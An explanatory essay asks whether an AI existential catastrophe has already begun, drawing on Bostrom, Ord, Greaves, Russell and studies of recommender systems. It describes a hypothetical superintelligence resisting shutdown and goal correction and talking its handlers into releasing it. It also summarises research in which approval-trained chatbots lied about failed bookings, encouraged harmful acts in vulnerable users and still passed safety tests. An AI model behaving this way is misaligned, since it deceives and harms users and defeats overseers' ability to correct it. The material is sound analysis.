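# Has an AI existential catastrophe already begun? The arguments and the evidence

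## Existential catastrophe and the standard takeover scenario

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Most people who write about AI as a possible cause describe a future in which a very capable system escapes human control and humans never regain it. Some argue instead that the catastrophe has already begun, because social media feeds that maximise engagement, chatbots trained on user approval, or corporations and markets already steer the world away from what people want. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence about feeds, chatbots and firms, and partly on what "existential catastrophe" means.

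### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" to the field in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies dangers by scope and intensity. The scope can be personal, local or global, with global dangers threatening all of humanity. The intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or find ways to live with it, and "terminal" if the harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

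A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would not count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

A decade later, Bostrom (2013) refined the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Extinction now counted only if it was premature, since life will eventually become physically impossible, and the potential at stake became potential "for desirable future development". The paper defines "humanity" as intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, so descendants who had changed beyond recognition could still carry that potential. Bostrom also described ways humanity could lose its potential without dying out. It might stagnate for ever below the technology it could have reached, or reach that technology in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", such as a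 rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, where nobody could enjoy the wealth.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential and names three forms of it. The first is extinction. The second is an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord described a ruined environment that reduces humans to foragers for ever. The third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. Ord's example in the interview was a totalitarian regime that rises to global power and enslaves people.

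All three outcomes are permanent. Extinction is permanent by nature, and the word "unrecoverable" distinguishes the other two from a collapse or tyranny that would be horrible but survivable. Ord excludes "new dark ages" because humanity could recover from them, and Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw later. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), makes the same distinction. It says a catastrophic risk can affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery, while an existential risk does not allow it.

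Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that shows why these authors care so much about that line. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could restart human history, which had perhaps a billion years left.

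A permanent loss can also be painless at the time. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the damage to their prospects may already be irreversible. Ord leaves the threshold for existential catastrophe vague. Most of humanity's potential must be gone, but a remote chance of recovery may remain.

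That raises a problem, because people living through a loss can rarely be certain that it is permanent. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian takeover that AI makes possible. Suppose an existential catastrophe is an event that does, as things turn out, cost humanity most of the value of its future. Then nobody can say for sure, just after the takeover, that one has occurred, since the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition by expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. An event C then counts if

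$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E_X[V])$$

Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future before C, $E_C[V]$ is its expected value given the probabilities that C would bring about, and $E_X[V]$ is the equivalent for immediate, painless extinction. So C is an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by more than a fraction α of the reduction that extinction would cause. Greaves thinks 90% is a possible value for α and that 50% is also reasonable.

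The choice between these definitions matters to any claim that a catastrophe has begun. An event that leaves humanity a one-in-twenty chance of recovering its whole future, and otherwise nothing, removes 95% of the expected value. It is therefore an existential catastrophe by the expected-value definition, even with α at 90%, but if humanity does recover its future, it was not one by the definition based on results.

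Greaves also describes a case, "Secret lock-in", in which nearly everyone fails to notice the catastrophe. A dictatorship takes over the world. People organise a resistance and hope to win within their lifetimes, but only the regime's inner core knows that its AI technology has made its rule permanent. On Greaves's preferred reading, the catastrophe came with the takeover, and anyone who found out later would only be getting bad news about something that had already happened. So widespread disbelief does not rule out that a catastrophe has happened, though it is hardly evidence that one has.

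### Risks and risk factors

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but writers often blur the two. Convergence Analysis cites a pandemic model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that gives the odds of an outbreak "causing an existential risk". Bostrom also told the journal Global Policy that existential risk "has never happened in all of human history". He must mean the catastrophe, because his 2002 paper dates the first man-made existential *risk* to the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because he judges risk by what people can rule out on the evidence they have.

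*Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines a risk factor as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. It need not be able to cause one directly. Ord's leading example, in the interview with Fitch, is war between great powers. Ruling that out for the next hundred years would, he suggests, remove perhaps a tenth of the total risk. Another example is mass unemployment from AI, which might drive distressed countries to radical policies and leave humanity less able to deal with other threats.

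So a present-day harm from AI could greatly affect humanity's chances of survival without being an existential catastrophe. Much of the disagreement over whether the catastrophe has begun arises because some people are looking at harms of this kind and others at existential catastrophe itself.

### How a takeover would happen

The standard scenario starts from a familiar kind of failure. Suppose the manager of a call centre wants callers to get their problems solved, but solved problems are hard to count, so the manager counts calls per hour and promotes whoever handles the most. Agents who hang up on difficult callers get through more calls, and after a few rounds of promotion they run the call centre. Calls per hour is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what someone actually wants. The repeated promotion of high scorers is optimisation pressure. The outcome is misaligned,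 meaning that it differs from what the people affected want or would endorse, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

Software can fail in the same way. Grey and Segerie call it "specification gaming" when a system follows its instructions to the letter but violates their intent. A better manager can fix a bad call centre, but a takeover requires a system too capable for its makers to correct. The usual candidate is a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

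Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the best-known illustration, the paperclip maximiser. A well-meaning team, by mistake, designs a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is a reply to many people's first reaction, that anything so clever would see how pointless paperclips are. A machine could understand perfectly well that humans find its goal absurd, but this would not change what it pursues unless the goal itself referred to human opinion. Bostrom finds support in David Hume's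 view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but does not rest the thesis on it. Even if some moral facts would move any fully rational being, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely engineers are to build a system with a harmful goal. Bostrom adds that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. He made that judgement in 2012, before companies trained AI on huge amounts of human writing, and it is more open to dispute than the thesis itself.

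A strange goal becomes dangerous through instrumental convergence, an idea that Bostrom develops from earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A paperclip maximiser can't make paperclips after someone switches it off, so it would favour plans in which it stays on. It would also favour plans in which nobody rewrites its goal, because with a new goal it would make something else. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". Raw materials would help it too. Pursuing these aims could lead the machine to harm people without any malice. Kasirzadeh (2024) writes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that it might kill people to prevent them from deactivating it, or use their bodies as material.

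Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible to others, for example, or to free the storage space taken up by a part of them that it will hardly ever use. The argument also assumes an agent that has a goal about the future and can plan towards it. It is far from obvious that a program for ranking posts, or a corporation, fits that description.

People then lose control. They see the factories spreading and try to stop the machine, but by that stage, on Bostrom's 2003 account, a superintelligence could kill its opponents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their interference. Running it on an isolated computer with only a text connection might not help, because it could persuade its handlers to release it. There might also be little warning, because the last stretch from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence could take days.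 In conversation with Fitch, Ord compared the resulting human situation to that of chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but live at the mercy of a more intelligent species.

People can correct a wrong goal in a weak system. If the system has an instrumental reason to prevent the correction and is capable enough to succeed, the mistake becomes permanent. The outcome need not look like a disaster. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people today might judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

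### One decisive moment

In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord follows ordinary usage and applies the word "catastrophe" to a single decisive event rather than a series of events that add up to something bad. He concludes that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe only once, at "the decisive moment" in its history when it failed. Kasirzadeh treats this as the conventional view and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until it collapses.

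The decisive moment need not be dramatic. Convergence Analysis collects other remarks by Ord that allow for slow catastrophes. For example, if present actions almost guarantee that climate change will destroy humanity after this century, the catastrophe happens now. Ord dates such cases by the point of no return, even if the visible effects come much later. Bostrom's 2002 paper also has a category for slow endings, the "whimper", in which an advanced civilisation moves gradually but irrevocably away from the things people value. Near-term choices may decide whether that process begins.

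Under these definitions, therefore, a catastrophe is already in progress if we have passed the point of no return, even if daily life still looks normal.

### Four claims that people run together

"The AI catastrophe is already here" can mean at least four things, which need different arguments. For example, someone could think that corporations behave like a misaligned superintelligence but deny that any existential catastrophe has begun. "Already-underway claim" refers to claims (a) and (b) below.

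- (a) The catastrophe has happened. Humanity has passed the point of no return and lost most of its potential, even though ordinary life goes on and few people have noticed.
- (b) The catastrophe has begun, and people can still stop it. Misaligned optimisation is already doing the damage that would end in permanent loss, but the point of no return lies ahead.
- (c) Existing institutions already behave like a misaligned superintelligence. Corporations, markets or platforms pursue proxy objectives such as profit or clicks with more power than any individual has, and they resist correction much as the machine in the takeover scenario would.
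- (d) Whether a loss counts as existential depends on the definition and on whose losses count. The destruction of a people is total for that people, while someone who takes humanity as the unit will class it, as Bostrom does, as a local harm.

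## The case that engagement-maximising systems are misaligned AI already at work

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long warned that future machines might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. He thinks the software that already decides what people see on social media is an early and rather stupid example. "It's something that's unfolding now," he said of the risk (Davis, 2021, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*).

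Russell set out the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under control. Engineers typically design a feed to maximise the chance that a user clicks on what it offers. According to Russell, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to offer things the user already likes. He argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software learns to move users towards the extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

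Russell repeated the argument in the 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. *This year's Reith Lectures ask* (Leszkiewicz, 2021) quotes the claim that these algorithms "have more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". Russell also called them unintelligent. He joked that they don't know humans exist and can't protect themselves, "but fortunately they have corporations for that" (quoted in Computing's *Social media*). In the takeover scenario, a machine stays on because staying on serves its plan. A feed has no such plan, but a company that profits from it has a financial reason to keep it running.

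The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar claim with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, in the *New York Times* essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023): "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost." That AI was primitive and only chose among posts that people had written. They argued that it still increased polarisation, harmed mental health and "unravelled" democracy, and that people have failed to fix social media because too many institutions now depend on it. They described language models, which can write the posts themselves, as the second contact.

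Despite the words "humanity lost", the essay treats the catastrophe as avoidable. It ends with the statement that "we can still choose which future we want with A.I.", and it places the permanent loss, a curtain of illusions that people might never be able to tear away, in the future. Russell doesn't say that humanity has lost most of its potential either. So both cases are at most versions of claim (b), that the damage has begun and people can still stop it. Both also need a mechanism that links the damage to misaligned AI, because many other things harm democracy.

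### How a feed chooses

A recommender system has to pick a few posts out of an enormous supply, and do it fast enough that nobody notices a delay. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a process that differs little between the big platforms:

1. A quick, rough filter cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates.
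2. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching it. The model works from records of how similar users treated similar posts.
3. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It puts the highest-scoring posts first, with some adjustments, for example to stop one prolific poster from filling the screen.
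5. The platform records what the user does, and engineers retrain the model on those records.

Facebook's version from 2018 had roughly this form:

$$\text{score}(u,p) = a_{u,p} \sum_k w_k \, P_k(u,p)$$

$P_k(u,p)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $k$ on post $p$, $w_k$ is the weight engineers give to that action, and $a_{u,p}$ is a multiplier for how close the user is to whoever posted it.

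The weights strongly affect which posts rank first. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, while an angry political post has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a reshare. The photo scores 0.08 and the political post 0.14, so the political post ranks first. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5, after its staff found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. With that weight, the photo ranks first, by about 0.05 to 0.03. But Facebook kept a high weight on comments, which divisive posts tend to attract. Narayanan suspects that the fix backfired for this reason but says that nobody outside the company can be sure.

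Platforms ultimately want revenue and users who come back, but no one can trace either to a single post on a single evening. Clicks can be counted immediately, for every post and in huge numbers, so platforms use engagement as a stand-in, much as a call-centre manager uses calls per hour. It fails in similar ways. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through and filled up with misleading thumbnails. It then switched to watch time.

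### What the score leaves out

Engineers can correct a bad weight once they notice it, but a score that omits something people care about is a harder problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designer can include only $J$ of them in the target, with $J < L$, and a machine then keeps raising its score on that target.

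They proved that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose the process has settled while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that counts towards its score. Its score would rise, so the process had not settled.

Their illustration is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People want the sum of the four to be as high as possible. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the ranker maximises only revenue and engagement quality. Those two rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to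 zero, and the total is about 14.1. In the simulation, the total improved for a while before it levelled off and dropped, so a company that checked early would have thought the system was working.

A further theorem gives two conditions for the loss to have no limit. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the set of attainable worlds above any given level of welfare must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, the second condition means that people can't make up for endless losses in one thing with gains in another. That seems true of many things people value, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed it and did not measure it.

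The theorems also assume that nobody changes the target. In the same model, a human can end up better off by revising the target at regular intervals as the neglected attributes decline. Platforms do revise their targets, as YouTube and Facebook did, whereas nobody can correct the paperclip maximiser. Later theorists have also considered limiting how hard the machine optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in connection with this idea.

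The way a company decides whether to keep a revision is less reassuring. Early in 2021, Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model that recognised posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and then ranked the bad ones lower. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Narayanan cites this as an example of what is wrong with engagement optimisation. It is perhaps the clearest case of misalignment in the argument, because Facebook had a measure of what its users thought was good and largely favoured engagement when the two conflicted.

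### Changing the user

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat people's values as fixed, whereas Russell claims that the software changes them. His idea starts from the observation that a system scored on predicting clicks can do better either because its predictions improve or because people become easier to predict.

A hypothetical example shows when changing a user's tastes gets more clicks. A platform can show the user broad content, which gets 0.10 clicks a day indefinitely, or provocative content, which gets only 0.07 a day at first. After ten days, the provocative content has shifted the user's tastes and gets 0.20 clicks a day from then on.

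| Days counted | Broad content, total clicks | Provocative content, total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Software that maximises each day's clicks always picks broad content, because its 0.10 is higher than provocative content's 0.07, and it leaves the user's tastes alone. Software that maximises total clicks over 30 days picks provocative content, which changes the user's tastes. The two options reach the same total at day 13. The systems differ only in how far ahead they count, and neither has to be programmed to manipulate anyone. The example assumes two disputed claims, that feeds can change users' tastes and that doing so increases total clicks.

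The same assumption runs through the computer simulations that followed Russell's book. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked at recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise reward over many steps. They drew the causes and effects as a diagram. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded behaviour and on to the reward, which is what the designers intend. Another path runs through the user's mind:

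$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{reward}$$

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a system can raise its reward by changing users' opinions. The system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect opinions. This definition is useful because it doesn't require anyone to judge the system's intentions.

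Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simple simulation in which a recommender offers 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Articles from the opposing side make users more attached to their own, a rule based on studies of social media users. The chance of a click can't rise above 75%.

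The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly offered right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked but which hardened the user's views. After that it offered left-wing articles and got clicks. It used a similar strategy on every type of user except the centrist. The model of polarisation is greatly simplified, as Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find a strategy of this kind if one exists, but it can't show that one exists on Facebook.

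*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared long-sighted and short-sighted recommenders on simulated users. The users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer, and some tastes made them more predictable than others. The long-sighted recommender steered them towards one of the more predictable sets of tastes and scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one.

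Carroll and colleagues also valued the same choices by the tastes that users had started with. By that measure, the items people chose under the long-sighted system were worth −0.08, compared with 1.99 under the short-sighted one. The long-sighted system had produced users who were very engaged with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start.

Carroll and colleagues also tried a remedy. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so a recommender shouldn't simply freeze their tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans had raised the same difficulty with the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently and then gets a feed that ignores it. Carroll and colleagues therefore penalised the recommender when users' tastes strayed from "safe shifts", such as the path they would have followed with a random feed. The feed's value, judged by users' original tastes,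 rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Engagement was then lower than with the short-sighted system, so a company that cares only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the remedy.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a remedy that limits both how far a system may move someone's preferences in a single step and how far it may move them in total over time. Both limits apply to the change relative to what would have happened under a baseline system, and the choice of baseline depends on culture and context. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their views from drifting. In that model, these users can limit the drift, but they consume less content. Real people probably do this to some extent, so the earlier simulations, which assumed passive users, are likely to overstate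 how easily a feed can steer people.

### Systems that don't plan

The result in the invented example depends entirely on the software counting 30 days of clicks. Most rankers at the centre of real feeds predict only the user's next action, such as whether they will click, comment or keep watching. In that example, software of this kind would choose broad content every day. Russell's claim that the algorithm learns to modify its environment "like any rational entity" seems to describe a planner, which most real rankers were not.

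Changing what a person wants is also difficult. Even if it made clicks slightly easier to predict, the benefit might be too small to detect, or tiny compared with that of finding things the person already likes. People have not become very predictable. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. New information is easy to mistake for new preferences. Someone who discovers a cookery channel and watches forty of its videos may have wanted videos like these all along.

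The direct evidence was also thin when Russell made the argument. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues, who were sympathetic to it, wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also said they had designed their simulation so that a long-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that this would not happen in every real setting.

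The best reply is that preference change doesn't require planning, because selection can produce it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already demonstrated this on a small scale in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users or driving some of them away.

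Krueger and colleagues ran one of their tests on a game that a program plays against its own past. If the program cooperates, it loses half a point this round and gains a full point next round. They set the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop, in which they trained many copies of the program side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Programs in large populations now often cooperated. Each was still set to maximise only its current score, but those that happened to cooperate gained points a round later, scored better and got copied.

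Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy news service, where reading about a topic increased a user's interest in it and users came back more or less often depending on whether they liked the top story. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The effect appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers had built these changes into the environment, and the outer loop added pressure to increase them.

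Platforms also have outer loops. Engineers continually retrain their models and compare versions in A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. A common measure is how many people open the app on a given day. Suppose engineers in the earlier invented example compare two rankers that both look only one day ahead. One works correctly, and the other has a bug that makes it overrate provocative content. In a one-week test, the correct ranker gets 0.70 clicks and the faulty one gets 0.49, so the engineers discard the faulty one. In a 30-day test, the faulty ranker gets 4.7 clicks and the correct one gets 3.0, so they deploy the faulty one to everyone. They have unknowingly selected a ranker for its effect on people's tastes, even though it looks only one day ahead.

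This pressure doesn't always act against users, and its strength depends on how long the tests run. Narayanan writes that six months is too long for most A/B tests, although companies run a few very long ones for important decisions. In one of these, Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. The longer test made the product less annoying in that case. Selection for return visits favours whatever brings people back, which might be a change in their tastes or a better service.

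Engineers have since begun to build recommenders that optimise for more than the next click. Carroll and colleagues already mentioned work on reinforcement learning at YouTube and Meta. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) raises the concern that maximising immediate engagement can harm users in the long run. Return visits are rare and arrive late, which makes them hard to optimise directly. Its system instead learns from what users do soon after a recommendation, including whether they go down a "rabbit hole" or react badly, and treats this as an early sign of whether they will stay. In long A/B tests, engagement and retention both rose significantly. The objection that deployed systems optimise only for the next click was much stronger in 2021 than it is in 2026. A system that optimises for retention still might not change anyone's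 preferences, but changing them could now help it reach its target.

Retraining also makes the question harder to settle from outside. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, explains how a temporary change to a feed can become permanent. The platform boosts some type of content, users respond, and the platform retrains the system on their responses, so the feed stays different after the boost ends. In the paper's model, the system had underestimated a taste that users already had. An observer would see the feed and users' behaviour change together, as Russell predicts, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

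The version of Russell's argument in which an algorithm deliberately brainwashes its users therefore has little support. The version based on selection is more plausible and still describes misalignment. Simulations cannot show whether feeds have changed people's politics or harmed their health, so answering that question requires experiments on real users.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

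In the essay by Harari and colleagues, the second contact came with language models. After initial training, companies adjust these models using ratings, often from paid raters and increasingly from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Approval then becomes the proxy objective, and it differs from helpfulness whenever people approve of something that is bad for them, such as flattery. Earlier researchers had found that chatbots tend to confirm what users already believe, which the field calls sycophancy, although it wasn't clear how much of this came from the ratings.

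In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far the pressure could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated the replies. They then retrained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

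The chatbots learned harmful behaviour in all four situations tested. Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rated it highly when it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them, and even to advise them on how to do it. Other users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the other two situations, it played down the dangers when users were considering something harmful for the first time, and strongly agreed with political opinions however extreme they were. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned to behave harmfully.

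Not everyone who consults a therapy chatbot would reward it for bad advice, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints in their background, for example that they were gullible or depended heavily on the therapist, and encouraged their harmful plans. It gave everyone else sensible advice. Personalising its advice in this way maximised approval, which is what it was trained to do. Training on ratings from paid raters is safer in this one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and so can't tailor its replies to that person's weaknesses.

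Obvious precautions helped less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, hardly changed the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying but learned to talk users out of making a booking, which is harder to spot. When the chatbot could write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

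The experiment involved no real people, and the simulated ratings are plausible for a minority of users at best. But one objection that applies to feeds, that learning to manipulate users requires a long horizon, doesn't apply here, because the chatbot learned to do it in conversations of only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get significantly worse. A feed that changes someone's tastes has to get fewer clicks for a while before the change brings in more. Flattery gets a thumbs up immediately, so even training that counts only immediate ratings will reinforce it. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that its users already had, which is easier than giving them new preferences.

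Harm of this kind is also easy to miss. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often didn't change. The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored the same as the original model. Safety training improved the scores, but the chatbot kept giving the same advice. A company that looked only at those scores and its average user ratings would have concluded that its product was safe and that people liked it more after every round of training.

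## The case that corporations and markets are already misaligned superintelligences

A company that keeps a manipulative chatbot because the chatbot's ratings rise is also pursuing a proxy objective, usually profit. Some writers conclude that the company, or the market that rewards it, is the misaligned superintelligence. This is claim (c), and the idea behind it is older than the digital computer.

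### From Samuel Butler to "slow AI"

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving and that people were becoming their servants, since more and more people spent their lives tending machinery. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), extended the idea to organisations. His book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) called corporations, armies and government bureaus "machines of flesh and blood" and warned that they, like metal machines, would give the right answers only to people who asked the right questions.

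Two science fiction writers revived the comparison in December 2017. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that the AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, which is what "every tech startup wishes it could do". He argued that corporations, like the imaginary AI, lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. The people who run corporations have insight, he argued, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

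In a talk, Charles Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" because they are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. Whether a firm sells cars or beer, it needs revenue, so making money becomes an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense. Stross called it "as vital to them as breathing".

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of catastrophic risks, applied the idea to the whole economy. According to notes on a March 2023 talk, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch* (2023), he described capitalism as a superintelligence that is already misaligned. In his account, it uses everyone's intelligence to turn labour, ideas and natural resources into capital, which takes the place of paperclips. Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the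 Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), Hagens attributed this process to the economy's compulsion to grow. Schmachtenberger thought growth was a by-product of "narrow goal-achieving", in which each party gathers extra resources to secure its own goal, its rivals feel less secure and do the same, and total consumption rises without anyone intending it.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made the broadest claim in a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He said superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have abilities that individuals lack. Weyl didn't call these institutions misaligned. He worried about engineers building digital systems apart from people, without the human feedback that keeps a system stable. If he is right that religions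 and democracies count as superintelligences, people have lived with superintelligence throughout recorded history, and superhuman ability alone can't amount to a catastrophe.

These writers also disagree about what the comparison implies about future AI. Chiang uses it to explain away the fear of superintelligence. Stross and Schmachtenberger use it to predict how AI will behave, because they think AI will serve the goals of the organisations that build it. But like Chiang, Stross dismissed the idea of a self-improving superintelligence, which he considered a reinvention of Christianity. His prediction was about less independent software, which he expected companies to use much as they had used earlier technologies.

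### Four premises and four companies

The argument behind these statements has four premises:

- A firm pursues a measurable target.
- It can do things that no individual can.
- It resists attempts to correct it.
- It shifts costs onto people who have no say in its decisions.

Something that fully met all four conditions would closely resemble the machine in the takeover scenario.

Facebook is Chiang's own example of a firm with a measurable target. In 2017 he asked why Facebook, unlike many apps, sold no ad-free version, and answered that its goal was to show people adverts. Its parent company, Meta, started selling an ad-free subscription in Europe in November 2023, after courts and regulators there had restricted its use of personal data for advertising. Chiang was roughly right, since Meta offered the subscription only when the law made its existing approach more expensive.

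But firms don't pursue profit as single-mindedly as the hypothetical paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. Stross says that they also pursue their stated purpose, expansion and whatever the people in charge want. Schmachtenberger says that a public company has a legal duty to maximise profit, while Stross cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls the claim that companies must put profit above everything else a "lie". Doctorow seems nearer the truth, at least in the United States, where courts rarely overrule directors' business judgement, though investors can still put pressure on directors by selling their shares.

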